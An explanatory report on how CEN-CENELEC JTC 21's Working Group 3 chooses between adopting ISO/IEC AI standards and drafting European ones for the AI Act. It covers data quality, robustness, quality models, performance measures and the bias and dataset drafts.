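# European AI standards in CEN-CENELEC JTC 21 Working Group 3: adopting ISO/IEC texts or writing new ones

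## How an international AI standard can become a European one

The committee CEN-CENELEC JTC 21 writes Europe's technical standards for artificial intelligence. Its parent bodies are CEN, the European Committee for Standardization, and CENELEC, which covers electrical engineering. According to the European Commission, they set it up in June 2021 to draft AI standards, including those that support the EU's AI Act. Experts from industry, civil society and universities take part through their national standards bodies.

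JTC 21's international counterpart is ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 (SC 42), which writes AI standards for ISO and IEC, the global equivalents of CEN and CENELEC. In CEN-CENELEC's *Business Plan for JTC 21* (2022), the European committee undertook to avoid duplicating that work where it could and to consider adopting SC 42's standards. It planned to draft its own "home-grown" standards for specifically European needs that other organisations were not already covering. Its examples of what was specific to Europe included fundamental rights, EU ethics guidelines and the timetable of the AI Act.

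The same plan lists many topics under engineering, including accuracy, robustness, data, bias and explainability. Working Group 3 (WG 3) handles the engineering standards. For each one, it can adopt a text from SC 42, modify one, or write its own.

### European standards and harmonised standards

A European standard, or EN, is a text that the national members of CEN or CENELEC have approved. Each member must then publish it unchanged as a national standard and withdraw any conflicting national standards. These steps do not give the text a role in EU law.

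A harmonised standard is a European standard that CEN and CENELEC write at the Commission's formal request to support a particular law. It has legal effect only once the Commission publishes its reference in the Official Journal, the EU's gazette. So a text can be a European standard without being a harmonised one, and a harmonised standard can wait a long time for citation or never receive it. This distinction is central to the dispute over WG 3's work. Adopting an international text may be a quick way to get a European standard, but that standard may not help a company that has to comply with the AI Act.

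The newsletter writer adamleonsmith writes in *Understanding the different types of standards relevant to EU AI Act compliance* that the European bodies could in theory adopt standards that are "gibberish, blank, or plain wrong". Their approval alone therefore cannot carry legal weight. Citation usually follows publication by months or years.

The harmonised standards being prepared under the AI Act cover high-risk systems, which include AI for recruitment, credit scoring and policing. As Bisconti and Galisai (2026) explain in *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union*, the Act sets out the results and processes required of providers and leaves the design of the systems to them. A provider that follows a cited standard gains a presumption of conformity, which means authorities must accept that its system meets the requirements the standard covers unless they can prove otherwise.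 Following the standard is voluntary. A provider may instead use an ISO/IEC standard, a sector framework or its own internal specification, but it must then show how that document satisfies the Act.

The link between standard and law sits in an annex, usually known as Annex Z, which matches clauses of the standard to articles of the legislation. Bisconti and Galisai want this mapping to be traceable clause by clause, because a vague one weakens the presumption and invites litigation. (The lettering varies. CENELEC puts the legal mapping in Annex ZZ and uses Annex ZA for a table that swaps references to IEC standards for their European equivalents, whereas CEN uses Annex ZA for the legal mapping.)

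Consultants check drafts against the law before the Commission does. These checks are called HAS (harmonised standards) assessments, and the current contractor is Ernst & Young. For projects that CEN and ISO develop together, CEN and ISO's *Introduction to the Vienna Agreement and the different cooperation modalities* (2026) lists three points for assessment: the committee draft, if ISO circulates one, the public enquiry and the final vote. A finding of "lack of compliance" before the final vote suspends the ballot for up to 12 weeks, and the committees' leaders have seven weeks to agree on a remedy. They can revise the draft or remove its links with EU legislation. If they remove the links, the project can still produce an EN, but not a harmonised standard.

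Commission officials also follow the drafting, and several attend JTC 21's meetings as "European Counsellors", but they do not write the text. After a standard is published, the Commission reviews its substance against the Act and puts its reference forward for the Official Journal only if satisfied.

### The Vienna and Frankfurt agreements

Two agreements govern how international and European standards committees work together. ISO and CEN signed the Vienna Agreement in 1991 and codified it in 2001. IEC and CENELEC signed a separate agreement in 1991, revised it in 1996 and revised it again in October 2016, since when it has been called the Frankfurt Agreement. Both give priority to international work, mainly to avoid duplication, but allow Europe to depart from the international result when it does not suit European needs.

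The agreements differ in how a European vote begins. Under the Frankfurt Agreement, which CENELEC published as *IEC - CENELEC Agreement on Common planning of new work and parallel voting* (2016), the vote is automatic. When IEC puts a draft standard to a vote, CENELEC's members vote on the same draft over the same period, unless CENELEC's technical board has exempted it. *Cooperation between the international and European standards organizations*, by KAN, a German body for occupational safety and standardisation, confirms that the technical committees need no separate agreement for this. CENELEC must also offer its new projects to IEC first, unless they are incompatible with its stakeholders' needs. According to CEN-CENELEC, if IEC accepts a project, CENELEC stops its own work, and if IEC refuses, CENELEC carries on and keeps IEC informed.

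Under the Vienna Agreement, ISO and CEN committees decide project by project whether to work together, and each committee needs an active work item, which is an entry in its official work programme. The April 2026 edition of the guidelines merges two older documents and adds flowcharts for harmonised standards, including the options after a negative assessment. The highest aim is still for ISO and CEN to have identical standards, preferably with ISO leading the work.

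The documents that pass between the organisations have these names:

| Abbreviation | Name | Function |
|---|---|---|
| EN | European Standard | Replaces conflicting national standards in every member country |
| prEN | Draft European Standard | The text that goes to public enquiry, for national comments and a vote |
| DIS | Draft International Standard | ISO's equivalent of the prEN; IEC's is the committee draft for vote (CDV) |
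| FDIS | Final Draft International Standard | The text for the last international ballot, parallel to Europe's formal vote |
| TS | Technical Specification | Technical requirements with less standing than a full standard |
| TR | Technical Report | Information and guidance, without requirements |

ISO standards that carry an EN number make up 35% of CEN's portfolio, and the other 65% is purely European. CENELEC's share of international texts is far higher. When it signed the Frankfurt Agreement, close to 80% of its standards were identical to IEC publications or derived from them. International texts can also gain harmonised status. At the end of March 2026, 28.5% of the harmonised standards that CEN had offered for citation were ISO texts or derived from ISO texts. However, these figures cover every field from machinery to toys, so they are weak evidence about a law as new as the AI Act.

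### The routes

Identical adoption is the simplest course. CEN takes a published international standard and issues it as an EN without changing the technical content. The committee first votes on a new work item and then submits the text to public enquiry. The enquiry is mandatory, but CEN skips the formal vote if the result is positive. CEN also waives its usual rule that five members must commit to taking part. The European edition is labelled "EN ISO/IEC" followed by the international number. The committee cannot correct the text on this route, so if the international standard defines risk or quality in a way that does not match the AI Act, the European edition has the same mismatch.

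When an international standard does not fit European law, the committee can adopt it with common modifications. CENELEC's *Frequently Asked Questions on the Frankfurt Agreement* (2017) defines these as alterations, additions or deletions that CENELEC's national committees approve and that form part of the EN. With them, Europe can keep most of the international text and change the parts that European law requires it to change. An electrical standard modified in this way loses the "IEC" in its number, so EN IEC 6xxxx becomes EN 6xxxx. According to CENELEC's *Common modifications to IEC (draft) standards*, if the EN is already available, the changes take the form of a separate European amendment, which CENELEC then offers to IEC for the next revision.

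CEN and ISO prefer to revise the shared text together, and they accept a modified European version only when that is impossible. The modified version needs a different number and an explanation of every change. Modified ISO standards make up only 0.17% of CEN's portfolio. *Alignment between European and International standards* (2025), a report from the EU's High-Level Forum on standardisation, describes how the need for modification arises in electrical standards. The consultants' comments go to the IEC committee, and if it rejects them because they do not suit members elsewhere, Europe has to make the changes alone.

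Parallel development avoids some of this by involving Europe while the text is still a draft. One organisation leads the drafting under its own rules, while the other comments on early versions and may send representatives to meetings. Members of both then vote at the same time, for 12 weeks at the enquiry stage and for eight on the final draft. The lead committee deals with the comments from both sides. ISO leads by default. CEN can lead only with a stated justification and the agreement of a simple majority of the ISO committee's participating members from outside CEN.

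Whichever organisation leads the work, the CEN committee is responsible for the link with EU law. It supplies Annex Z for the drafts and deals with the consultants' comments. At publication, the annex appears only in the European edition. The two editions can therefore have identical technical clauses, but only the European one can be cited in the Official Journal of the EU.

Parallel votes can also produce different results. When IEC's members approve a draft that CENELEC's members reject, IEC still publishes it. CENELEC's technical committee can then propose either common modifications or an exemption, which means no European publication, according to CENELEC's *European Standards (EN IEC)*. CENELEC's members have reason to vote more cautiously in the European ballot than in the international one, because no country has to implement an IEC standard, while every member must adopt an EN and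 withdraw any conflicting national standards. Under the Vienna Agreement, the ISO and CEN committees can also decouple a project and continue separately.

A European text can also use an international standard without adopting it. A harmonised standard can contain a normative reference, which is a citation that makes another document indispensable for applying it. The cited document then counts towards compliance, but only to the extent of the reference and only through the harmonised standard, which must have reached the Official Journal. This lets JTC 21 borrow a test method or a set of definitions from SC 42 and keep the legal requirements in its own text, although a provider then has to follow both documents. The drafters of prEN 18286, the European standard for AI quality management systems, chose not to use normative references in this way, as adamleonsmith notes. They put the relationship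 to other standards into informative annexes with mapping tables, which leaves companies free to choose their technical methods.

The remaining option is a home-grown standard. A JTC 21 working group drafts the text, the members comment and vote at public enquiry, and a formal vote normally follows. According to JTC 21's business plan, an EN usually takes three to five years. When the plan was written, the draft AI Act implied that standards should be ready by the end of 2024. The drafters may base a home-grown standard on an existing ISO/IEC text or reuse portions of one. The finished standard can also become international, since ISO can adopt a CEN standard with minimal changes after a single ballot, and CENELEC offers all of its home-grown standards to IEC.

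The European Commission prefers international standards but wants new ones where those do not fit the law. It gives the example of ISO/IEC 42001, SC 42's standard for AI management systems. The Commission considers that the standard's goals and definitions do not match the quality management system the Act requires, so it requested a European standard instead.

### Texts from ISO/IEC JTC 1

SC 42 is a subcommittee of ISO/IEC JTC 1, the information technology committee that ISO and IEC run jointly. Its standards belong to both organisations, so it is not obvious which agreement should apply. JTC 1's standards were exempt from the automatic parallel procedures. An SC 42 draft became a European draft only if someone in Europe proposed it and won approval. If the Frankfurt rule had applied, each SC 42 draft would have gone to a European vote as soon as IEC's members received it.

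Since February 2024, technical board decision D175/011 has allowed joint committees such as JTC 21 to approve the adoption of JTC 1 standards and the start of parallel projects themselves, after an eight-week consultation. CEN's board had already let technical committees decide whether to adopt ISO technical specifications and reports, because it had approved every such request and each one took staff time and delayed the technical work (CEN, 2021). The Frankfurt Agreement does not cover technical specifications or reports, and CENELEC's board decides case by case on those from IEC.

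The exemption most likely removes only the automatic vote, which is a feature of the Frankfurt system. Vienna projects begin with a deliberate decision anyway, so JTC 21 and SC 42 can still agree to develop a text together on Vienna terms. This would explain why the forewords of some ISO/IEC standards cite the Vienna Agreement as the basis for work with JTC 21. Such a foreword is evidence of a joint project between the two committees. Whether the European edition counts as a harmonised standard under the AI Act depends on the Commission's request and on Annex Z, and its legal effect depends on citation in the Official Journal.

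## The case for adopting international standards, and what has been adopted

The first argument for adoption is that few people write standards. In its plan for JTC 21, CEN-CENELEC argued that cooperation with ISO/IEC would make "optimal use of European resources and expertise". SC 42 also has more finished work to draw on. By July 2026 it had published 44 standards and was developing 48 more, while JTC 21 had published 18, according to Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's standards authorities.

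The same experts often serve on both SC 42 and JTC 21. Luxembourg has one national commission, with 28 delegates, for both. In Germany, a single working committee on data follows both WG 3 and SC 42's data group, as the catalogue of the national standards body DIN (2025) shows. If Europe writes its own text on a subject that SC 42 has covered, some of these experts must do the work twice. They are already stretched. At JTC 21's plenary meeting in November 2025, Commission representatives blamed the delays to the AI Act standards largely on a shortage of technical expertise, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025).

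Adoption is also quicker. The JRC, the Commission's in-house research centre, noted in 2024 that writing a standard from scratch can take a long time, and that Europe could adopt ISO and IEC work instead. For example, Part 1 of WG 3's data quality standards went from the start of its public enquiry to publication in under five months, whereas a European standard usually takes three to five years. This comparison slightly favours adoption because it leaves out the years SC 42 spent on the text, though Europe did not have to repeat that work.

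The commercial argument for adopting international standards is that they make trade easier. CEN-CENELEC says that standardisation makes it "easier to sell products and services across the EU and beyond", and that one European standard is better than 34 conflicting national ones. The same reasoning can apply to companies that sell worldwide. If a firm has to measure the quality of its training data differently for European and Japanese customers, it pays for two sets of procedures, records and audits, and the second set may not make the product any better. Under the code of practice in the World Trade Organization's agreement on technical barriers to trade, standards bodies are also expected to build on international standards unless these would be ineffective or inappropriate, for instance because they offer too little protection.

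In 2025, JTC 21 asked national standards bodies whether to adopt ISO/IEC 42001 directly. ETUC reported that 21 approved, none disapproved and five abstained. Because the standard falls short of the AI Act's requirements, this support suggests that they see value in a common international text apart from its use for legal compliance.

JRC's 2023 *Analysis of the preliminary AI standardisation work plan* compared the international standards then under consideration with the requirements of the proposed AI Act. It found that the standards partly covered the requirements, and that JTC 21 planned dedicated European standards for many of the remaining gaps. This supports adopting the international standards that fit, rather than all of them, and spending Europe's scarce drafting time on what they don't cover.

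### Data quality: ISO/IEC 5259

The ISO/IEC 5259 series covers data quality for analytics and machine learning. Parts 1 to 4 went to public enquiry in Europe from January to April 2025, and CEN and CENELEC adopted all four that year. These are the clearest examples of adoption through WG 3. The catalogue record of CEN-CENELEC's *EN ISO/IEC 5259-1:2025* (2025) lists WG 3 as the drafting committee, but it had nothing to draft because CEN and CENELEC took over the text "without any modification". CEN approved part 1 on 18 May 2025, ten months after the international edition came out, and national bodies had until November to implement it.

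Part 1 provides the vocabulary and the overall framework. It defines data as having quality when they meet the organisation's own requirements for a specified context. A collection of chest X-rays from adults might therefore be excellent for one diagnostic system and useless for another that has to work on children.

Part 2 contains a data quality model, which is a set of characteristics such as completeness, along with measures for them and guidance on reporting the results. For example, a company might measure completeness as the share of records in which no required field is blank. The model builds on ISO data quality standards that predate the current use of machine learning.

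Part 3 sets requirements for how an organisation establishes, implements, maintains and continually improves a data quality management process. It provides a reference process that the organisation can tailor, but does not prescribe detailed methods or measurements. The requirements are generic enough for organisations of any type or size.

Part 4 covers how to handle training and evaluation data, from acquisition through pre-processing and labelling to use. It has separate guidelines for supervised learning (examples already labelled by people), unsupervised learning (no labels), semi-supervised learning (some labels), reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards) and analytics. The guidelines for supervised learning include ways of organising the labelling.

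A firm building a recruitment tool could use part 4 to organise the labelling of old job applications, the measures in part 2 to check the result, and part 3 to keep the checks going as new data arrive. But the firm would still decide what its data had to achieve, which leaves a good deal open when the law is concerned with the people whose applications the tool will sort. WG 3 is writing a separate European standard on datasets.

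The series also has a part 5, on governance by an organisation's leadership, and a part 6, on visualising data quality. ISO/IEC was still preparing both when it published part 1 in July 2024, and neither was in the batch that Europe adopted in 2025.

### Robustness of neural networks: ISO/IEC 24029

A neural network is robust if it keeps performing well when its inputs vary, as they nearly always do. Two scans of the same patient are never identical, because the patient moves slightly or the lighting changes, and rain and dirt affect the images from a car's cameras.

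Part 1 of ISO/IEC 24029 gives an overview of ways to assess the robustness of neural networks. It covers statistical methods, which calculate performance measures on test data; formal methods, which use mathematical proof; and empirical methods, such as field trials and benchmarking. CEN-CENELEC adopted it as a technical report, *CEN/CLC ISO/IEC/TR 24029-1:2023* (2023), in December 2023, 33 months after the international text was published. A company cannot meaningfully comply with it, because technical reports set no requirements.

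Part 2 sets out a method for using formal proof because, according to ISO/IEC (2023), statistical analysis can demonstrate but not prove that a system maintains its performance under varying conditions. For example, if a network correctly identifies a picture of a car, a tester can rotate the picture by one degree, then two, and check the answer each time, but cannot check the infinitely many angles in between.

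The property that formal methods try to prove in such a case is called local robustness. ISO/IEC's draft of part 2 illustrates it with exactly this kind of picture: every image produced by rotating the original within 5 degrees must also be classified as a car. In general terms, let *f* be the classifier, *x* a correctly classified input and *N(x)* the set of permitted variations of *x*. The network is locally robust at *x* if

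*f(x′) = f(x)* for every *x′* in *N(x)*.

To prove that a network meets a requirement, the developer builds a mathematical model of all the network's possible behaviours, writes the requirement as a mathematical statement, and runs a tool such as a solver to determine whether the statement holds. The tool may return a proof or a counterexample, such as a rotation of 3.2 degrees at which the network classifies a car as an aeroplane. It may also fail to reach a conclusion, and formal methods can be difficult to apply to large networks.

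A successful proof covers only one picture and one set of variations, not the other pictures in the dataset. A global robustness property would hold for all possible inputs, but it is harder to specify. Specifying one is feasible when each input has a clear meaning, as in an aircraft collision-avoidance system, but much less so for images, because a single pixel means nothing by itself. The draft also requires anyone using a stability criterion, which tests whether outputs stay the same across a domain, to state the range of inputs and outputs and the expected property. The developer decides whether 5 degrees is the right range for a particular product.

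The European history of part 2 is confusing. In July 2022 BSI, the British standards body, published *Draft BS ENISO/IEC 24029-2* (2022) for comment, and the "EN" in the title indicates that it expected a European edition. The foreword of the international standard, published in August 2023, also lists JTC 21 as a collaborator under the Vienna Agreement. Yet the catalogue entry for CEN-CENELEC's *prEN ISO/IEC 24029-2* reached stage 00.60, the close of a preliminary review, on 10 January 2023 and was still at that stage in December 2024.

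The European project seems to have been no more than a proposal. British records list it as BSI's *PWI NWIP adoption of ISO/IEC 24029-2* ("PWI" means preliminary work item). Voting on the international draft had already closed by then, so JTC 21 was probably too late to start a parallel project in the normal way. It did not activate the item before ISO/IEC published the standard, and the reason is not on record. JTC 21 could still have adopted the finished standard, as it later did with the data quality series, but there is no trace of a European edition. The foreword probably reflects a planned joint project that the European side never completed.

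Part 3, on statistical methods, is still a draft. The international vote on it had closed by 28 April 2026, according to the Serbian catalogue entry for the ISO/IEC draft. ETUC listed part 3 among WG 3's projects in December 2025, with ISO/IEC in the lead, but when DIN listed the draft from ISO/IEC (2026) in February 2026, it named only SC 42 and no European committee, and the title did not include "prEN". WG 3 may be following the work without a formal parallel vote. If so, Europe would need a separate decision to adopt part 3 once it is finished, which does not always happen, as part 2 shows.

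### Quality models: ISO/IEC 25059

Software engineers have long used a family of standards called SQuaRE (Systems and software Quality Requirements and Evaluation) to describe what makes software good. Its product quality model, ISO/IEC 25010, divides quality into characteristics such as reliability, security and maintainability, each with its own subcharacteristics. ISO/IEC 25059 extends the model to AI systems, which may learn during operation, work with noisy data or replace human decisions.

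Europe adopted the first edition as CEN-CENELEC's *EN ISO/IEC 25059:2024* (2024). CEN approved it on 1 August 2024, again without changes, fourteen months after international publication. SC 42 was soon revising it, and the text of the revision is available as CEN-CENELEC's *prEN ISO/IEC 25059* (2025). The additions to the ordinary product model are as follows, with the definitions paraphrased from the revised draft:

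| Added characteristic | Meaning |
|---|---|
| User controllability | How far a user can intervene appropriately and in time |
| Intervenability | How far an operator can intervene in time to prevent harm or a hazard |
| Functional adaptability | How far the system can learn from data or its own earlier actions and use this in later predictions |
| Robustness | How far the system can keep giving correct results under any circumstances |
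| Transparency | How far stakeholders receive appropriate information about the system |
| Environmental sustainability (new in the revision) | A state in which ecosystems and their functions last for present and future generations |

The standard also modifies "functional correctness", the degree to which a system gives correct results with the necessary precision. According to a note, AI systems, particularly those based on machine learning, do not usually achieve this in all observed circumstances. For quality in use, or quality as people experience it in a real setting, both editions include transparency and the mitigation of societal and ethical risks. In the revised draft, this mitigation covers fairness, privacy and labour practices, among other things. The revision also adds a model for AI services that includes traceability, adaptability and customisability.

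All this gives buyers, developers and auditors a shared checklist. A hospital ordering a diagnostic system could go through the characteristics and notice that its contract has no requirement on intervenability. Most of the characteristics are matters of degree, though, so the hospital would still have to decide how much robustness, for example, to require.

JTC 21 adopted the first edition when the text was already final, but the revision went through a parallel ISO and CEN vote from 18 December 2025 to 12 March 2026, so European members could comment while changes were still possible. The catalogue lists July 2027 as the publication date for the new European edition.

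The record in DIN (2026) does not show that JTC 21's WG 3 is responsible for this standard, although the subject matter is certainly engineering. The "WG 3" listed for the revision is SC 42's Working Group 3, on trustworthiness. For the European side, the record lists JTC 21 without a working group.

### Classification performance: ISO/IEC TS 4213

ISO/IEC TS 4213, a technical specification from 2022, concerns the measurement of how well machine learning systems classify things. Two of the basic measures in this field are precision and recall. Precision is the share of the system's positive results that are correct, and recall is the share of the real positives that the system finds:

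Precision = true positives / (true positives + false positives)

Recall = true positives / (true positives + false negatives)

An agreed method of measuring performance is useful because developers who can choose their own measure can make a poor system look good. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 patients have a tumour, and a system flags 60 patients, 40 of whom have one. Its precision is 40/60, or 67%, and its recall is 40/50, or 80%. Its accuracy is 97%, because it is right about 970 of the 1,000 patients, but a system that never flagged anyone would still have an accuracy of 95%, with a recall of zero.

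There is no sign that Europe adopted TS 4213, and the German record for it lists no European committee. Its status as a technical specification would not have prevented adoption, since JTC 21 has adopted another SC 42 technical specification, on treating unwanted bias.

SC 42 is now replacing it with a full international standard. The draft (ISO/IEC, 2026) covers regression (predicting a number), clustering (sorting data into groups without labels) and recommendation as well as classification. Europe again seems not to be taking part. In July 2026 DIN's catalogue listed the draft only under an SC 42 working group, although it named JTC 21 for the revision of ISO/IEC 25059. A missing entry is weaker evidence than a recorded refusal, but the two records are consistent.

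### How much of JTC 21's published work comes from ISO/IEC

The record of the four families is uneven:

| International text | Subject | European status | Key dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 5259, parts 1–4 | Data quality | Adopted unchanged through WG 3 | Enquiry January–April 2025; adopted 2025 |
| ISO/IEC TR 24029-1 | Overview of robustness assessment | Adopted as a technical report | December 2023 |
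| ISO/IEC 24029-2 | Formal methods for robustness | Proposed for adoption; no European edition found | Review closed January 2023 |
| ISO/IEC 24029-3 | Statistical methods for robustness | Listed among WG 3's projects; no European draft found | International vote closed by April 2026 |
| ISO/IEC 25059 | Quality models | First edition adopted unchanged; revision in parallel | August 2024; revision vote closed March 2026 |
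| ISO/IEC TS 4213 and its successor | Classification and other performance measures | No adoption found | Specification 2022; successor in draft 2026 |

Most of the documents published across JTC 21 are adopted texts. Portail Qualité reported 18 published documents in July 2026 and named five, all home-grown. Three are technical reports, on conformity assessment, data governance and environmental sustainability. The others are EN 18274, on the competence of AI ethicists, and EN 18286, on quality management. If these are the only home-grown texts, the other 13 (72%) come from ISO/IEC.

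The data sheet describes the five as "major" standards, so its list might be incomplete, but other catalogues give a similar result. The four data quality standards, the quality model and the robustness overview make six adopted texts. CEN-CENELEC's *CEN/CLC ISO/IEC/TR 24027:2023* (2023), a technical report on bias, and EN ISO/IEC 23053, a framework for machine learning systems, bring the total to eight. The catalogue page for CEN-CENELEC's *CEN/CLC/JTC 21* also lists the specification on unwanted bias and standards on the data life cycle and risk management, which makes eleven. The missing two are probably among the international standards on terminology, transparency and management systems.

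Counting the texts gives equal weight to an overview of robustness methods and a standard that a company can use to comply with the law. Of the five texts that JTC 21 wrote itself, only EN 18286 was written to meet the Commission's request for standards under the AI Act.

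## The case for European standards, and what Working Group 3 is writing

The argument for separate European standards starts from the AI Act's aim of protecting fundamental rights as well as safety. *Standardisation work in support of AI Act*, a set of slides from early 2024 by the Commission official Antoine-Alexandre André, describes the Act as product safety legislation with a "fundamental rights' layer". Ordinary product standards deal with harms such as a cut from a saw, and have had little reason to deal with a program that rejects applicants because of their ethnicity. SC 42 also writes for many countries that are not bound by the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights.

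### The Commission's request

The Commission first asked for AI standards in May 2023, more than a year before the Act became law. In that request, it already told CEN and CENELEC to minimise risks to health, safety and the rights in the Charter, according to the article *Standardised bias?*. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025) repealed and replaced that request, although CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) calls the new request an amendment. The Commission wanted the request to match the final text of the Act and needed a new deadline because the work was late. The ten subjects, which include datasets, accuracy and robustness, stayed the same.

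Under the 2025 request, the standards must help eliminate or minimise risks to people's health, safety and fundamental rights that arise from the design and development of high-risk systems. CEN and CENELEC must bring in experts on fundamental rights and data protection, and report every three months on how they are keeping the standards in line with those areas of law. Where applicable, the standards must also contain test methods and "objectively verifiable criteria".

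The drafters must take international work into account, but only "to the extent appropriate and without prejudice to" the request's other requirements, EU values and fundamental rights. CEN and CENELEC may base a harmonised standard wholly or partly on an ISO or IEC text if they can ensure that it is compatible with the Act's purpose and approach, including its definitions, objectives and obligations. For AI Act standards, the Commission has in effect reversed the Vienna and Frankfurt agreements' preference for international texts, so anyone who wants to use one has to show that it is compatible with the Act.

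The request also limits how JTC 21 can use normative references. JTC 21 cannot claim that a clause covers legal requirements if the clause only cites another standard that addresses them. If the cited standard takes a different approach to protecting rights, JTC 21 must say so in the foreword and Annex Z. It therefore could not publish a European standard that only refers readers to ISO/IEC 5259 and claim to have covered the Act's rules on data. It could still take a measure of completeness from ISO/IEC 5259 and set its own requirements for using it.

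### What international standards lack

The most detailed criticism of the international texts comes from the Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC). Its 2024 policy brief, *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, draws on the 2023 analysis of JTC 21's work plan by Soler Garrido, Fano Yela and colleagues. The brief represents its authors' views, which are not necessarily the Commission's official position.

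The JRC's main objection is that international standards tend to protect the objectives of organisations that use AI, whereas the Act protects individuals. A bank that uses AI to assess loans might count bad debts and lawsuits as its risks, but wrongly refusing a loan harms the customer even if it costs the bank nothing.

The JRC also finds that the international texts focus on the organisation, while the Act is concerned with the product. A company can have a sound management system and still sell a harmful product. The JRC wants European standards to add requirements for the AI system itself, from its conception to its monitoring after sale.

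The JRC's last major concern is how firm and testable the requirements are. A document that contains only recommendations cannot give a presumption of conformity. But the JRC also considers a long list of vague obligations "highly counterproductive". It wants clear criteria that a provider can follow and an assessor can check. It adds that existing international standards do not address many modern systems, such as those based on generative AI.

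The brief does not assess ISO/IEC 5259, 24029, 25059 or 4213 by number, and its criticisms fit them unevenly. The objection about organisations applies to 5259, and the one about firm requirements applies to part 1 of 24029. But 25059 and part 2 of 24029 are about the AI system itself, and their weakness is that they set no level it has to reach.

The JRC argues against relying on international standards alone, but it sees uses for parts of SC 42's work. It says that European standards can build on ISO/IEC's techniques for robustness, and that the international taxonomy of transparency could be a "solid foundation" if it covers what the Act needs.

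### Article 10 and an example from hiring

Article 10 of the AI Act sets rules for the data used to train, validate and test high-risk systems. The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. They must also have statistical properties suited to the people on whom the system will be used. Providers must examine the data for biases that are likely to endanger health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination, and take appropriate measures against them.

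According to the JRC, this requires several things that existing ISO/IEC work does not cover. Providers should choose their data measures based on the risks to people they have identified, and have evidence that these measures work. A company can report that 99% of the fields in its dataset are filled in without doing either.

Take an invented example. A company tests a hiring classifier on 500 qualified applicants, of whom 450 belong to group A and 50 to group B. The classifier finds 405 of those in group A and 25 of those in group B:

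| | Qualified applicants | Found by the classifier | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 450 | 405 | 0.90 |
| Group B | 50 | 25 | 0.50 |
| Both groups | 500 | 430 | 0.86 |

The classifier accepts only half of the qualified people in group B, even though its overall recall is a respectable 0.86. The overall figure doesn't show this because group B is so small. Even if the classifier rejected everyone in group B, overall recall would fall only to 0.81. Counting mistakes wouldn't reveal the problem either, since the classifier misses 45 qualified people in group A and only 25 in group B.

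Chance is unlikely to explain the gap. With 50 people, the 95% margin of error for group B is about 14 percentage points, which still leaves its recall far below group A's. If the test had included only ten qualified people from group B and the classifier had found five, the margin would have been about 31 points, and the company would have known much less about the size of the gap. This is one practical reason to require representative data.

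A measurement standard can specify how the company should calculate recall for each group, but not whether a difference of 0.40 is acceptable. The company could set its own limit, and ISO/IEC (2024), the specification on treating unwanted bias that JTC 21 adopted from SC 42, has a clause on acceptance criteria for the earliest stage of a system's life. But if the company can fill its vacancies from group A, it loses little by overlooking people in group B, so a limit based on its own interests might be too loose.

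The law does not set a number either. Article 10 requires "appropriate" measures, and EU discrimination law has no general numerical threshold. If the classifier puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage, a court would ask whether the employer had a legitimate aim and whether the means were appropriate and necessary.

A European standard could narrow the gap between the calculation and the legal judgement. The JRC expects standards to specify how providers choose metrics and thresholds and what evidence they must keep, rather than to fix metrics and thresholds for every system. In the hiring case, a standard could require the company to report recall by group, set a limit in advance based on the risk to applicants, and justify that limit in writing. The company would still make the decision, but an assessor could check how it did so.

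### The drafts on datasets and bias

WG 3 is writing two standards to support Article 10: prEN 18284, on the quality and governance of datasets, and prEN 18283, on managing bias. James Davenport of the University of Bath, the convenor of WG 3, outlined the drafts of 25 June 2025 in *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act Article 10 (Data)* (2025). Their main clauses were as follows:

| Clause | prEN 18284 (datasets) | prEN 18283 (bias) |
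|---|---|---|
| 6 | Governance of datasets, including planning | How bias appears in AI systems and datasets |
| 7 | Methods for raw data | Examples of bias |
| 8 | Methods for annotations | Requirements for managing bias |
| 9 | Release of a dataset | Assessment of bias |
| 10 | Maintenance and retirement of a dataset | Methods for reducing bias |
| 11 | Use of datasets in AI | Methods for reducing the impact of bias |

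In the dataset draft, clause 6 corresponds to Article 10(2) and links data planning to the provider's quality management system. Clauses 7 and 8 separate raw data from annotations, which are the labels that people add. For a hiring tool, the raw data might be old job applications and the annotations might be recruiters' verdicts on them. Both clauses deal with poisoning, where someone tampers with the data to corrupt the system. They refer to JTC 21's cybersecurity work on poisoning and to the bias standard for methods of removing bias.

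Clause 11 emphasizes the "semantic independence" of test data, which presumably means that the test data must differ from the training data in substance. If the same CV appears in both sets with a few words changed, the test will overstate how well the system performs.

The bias draft makes the same distinction between raw data and annotations, and the hiring example shows why. The recall figures are accurate only if the "qualified" labels are correct. If past recruiters underrated people in group B, some qualified applicants will be mislabeled and missing from the 50. The true recall for group B could then be lower than 0.50. A provider couldn't detect this from the existing labels and would have to examine how the recruiters judged applicants.

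Clause 8 contains the requirements for managing bias and connects them with risk management and quality management. Clause 9 includes a process for assessing bias in datasets and a subclause on measures of bias. Clause 10 covers reducing the bias itself, and clause 11 covers reducing its effects. A company might reduce the bias by correcting the recruiters' labels, and reduce its effects by adjusting how the model uses them, though these examples are not in the outline.

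The stated scope of the bias draft, prEN 18283, is open to one of the JRC's objections because it again starts from what organisations want. According to DIN's catalogue entry, *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the scope includes bias "unwanted by the AI Provider and AI Deployer according to their specification". The entry adds that the scope applies "in the context of the AI Act", which should stop a provider from escaping the standard by specifying a discriminatory system, but the final text will need to make this clear.

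Davenport's slides also show that the drafters lacked expertise in subjects that the case for a European standard depends on. He wrote "help welcomed" beside the subclause on measures of bias, and he asked for more input on the governance and life cycle of datasets.

#### Why the drafters left out Article 10(5)

To calculate recall for group B, the company has to know who belongs to it. If the groups are ethnic, this means processing sensitive data that EU data protection law normally bars it from using. Article 10(5) of the original Act allowed providers of high-risk systems to process such data when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They could do so only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not work. They also had to restrict access, record why they needed the data and delete it afterwards.

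WG 3 did not try to standardise this paragraph. Davenport explained that it is a conditional permission, not a requirement, and that the committee had no earlier work to build on and no specific knowledge of the subject. He asked how anyone could standardise phrases such as "strictly necessary". The omission makes sense, but it leaves providers without guidance on a step they may need to take before they can measure bias. The Commission has asked for standards that comprehensively cover Article 10, and Annex Z must identify any relevant requirements a standard leaves out.

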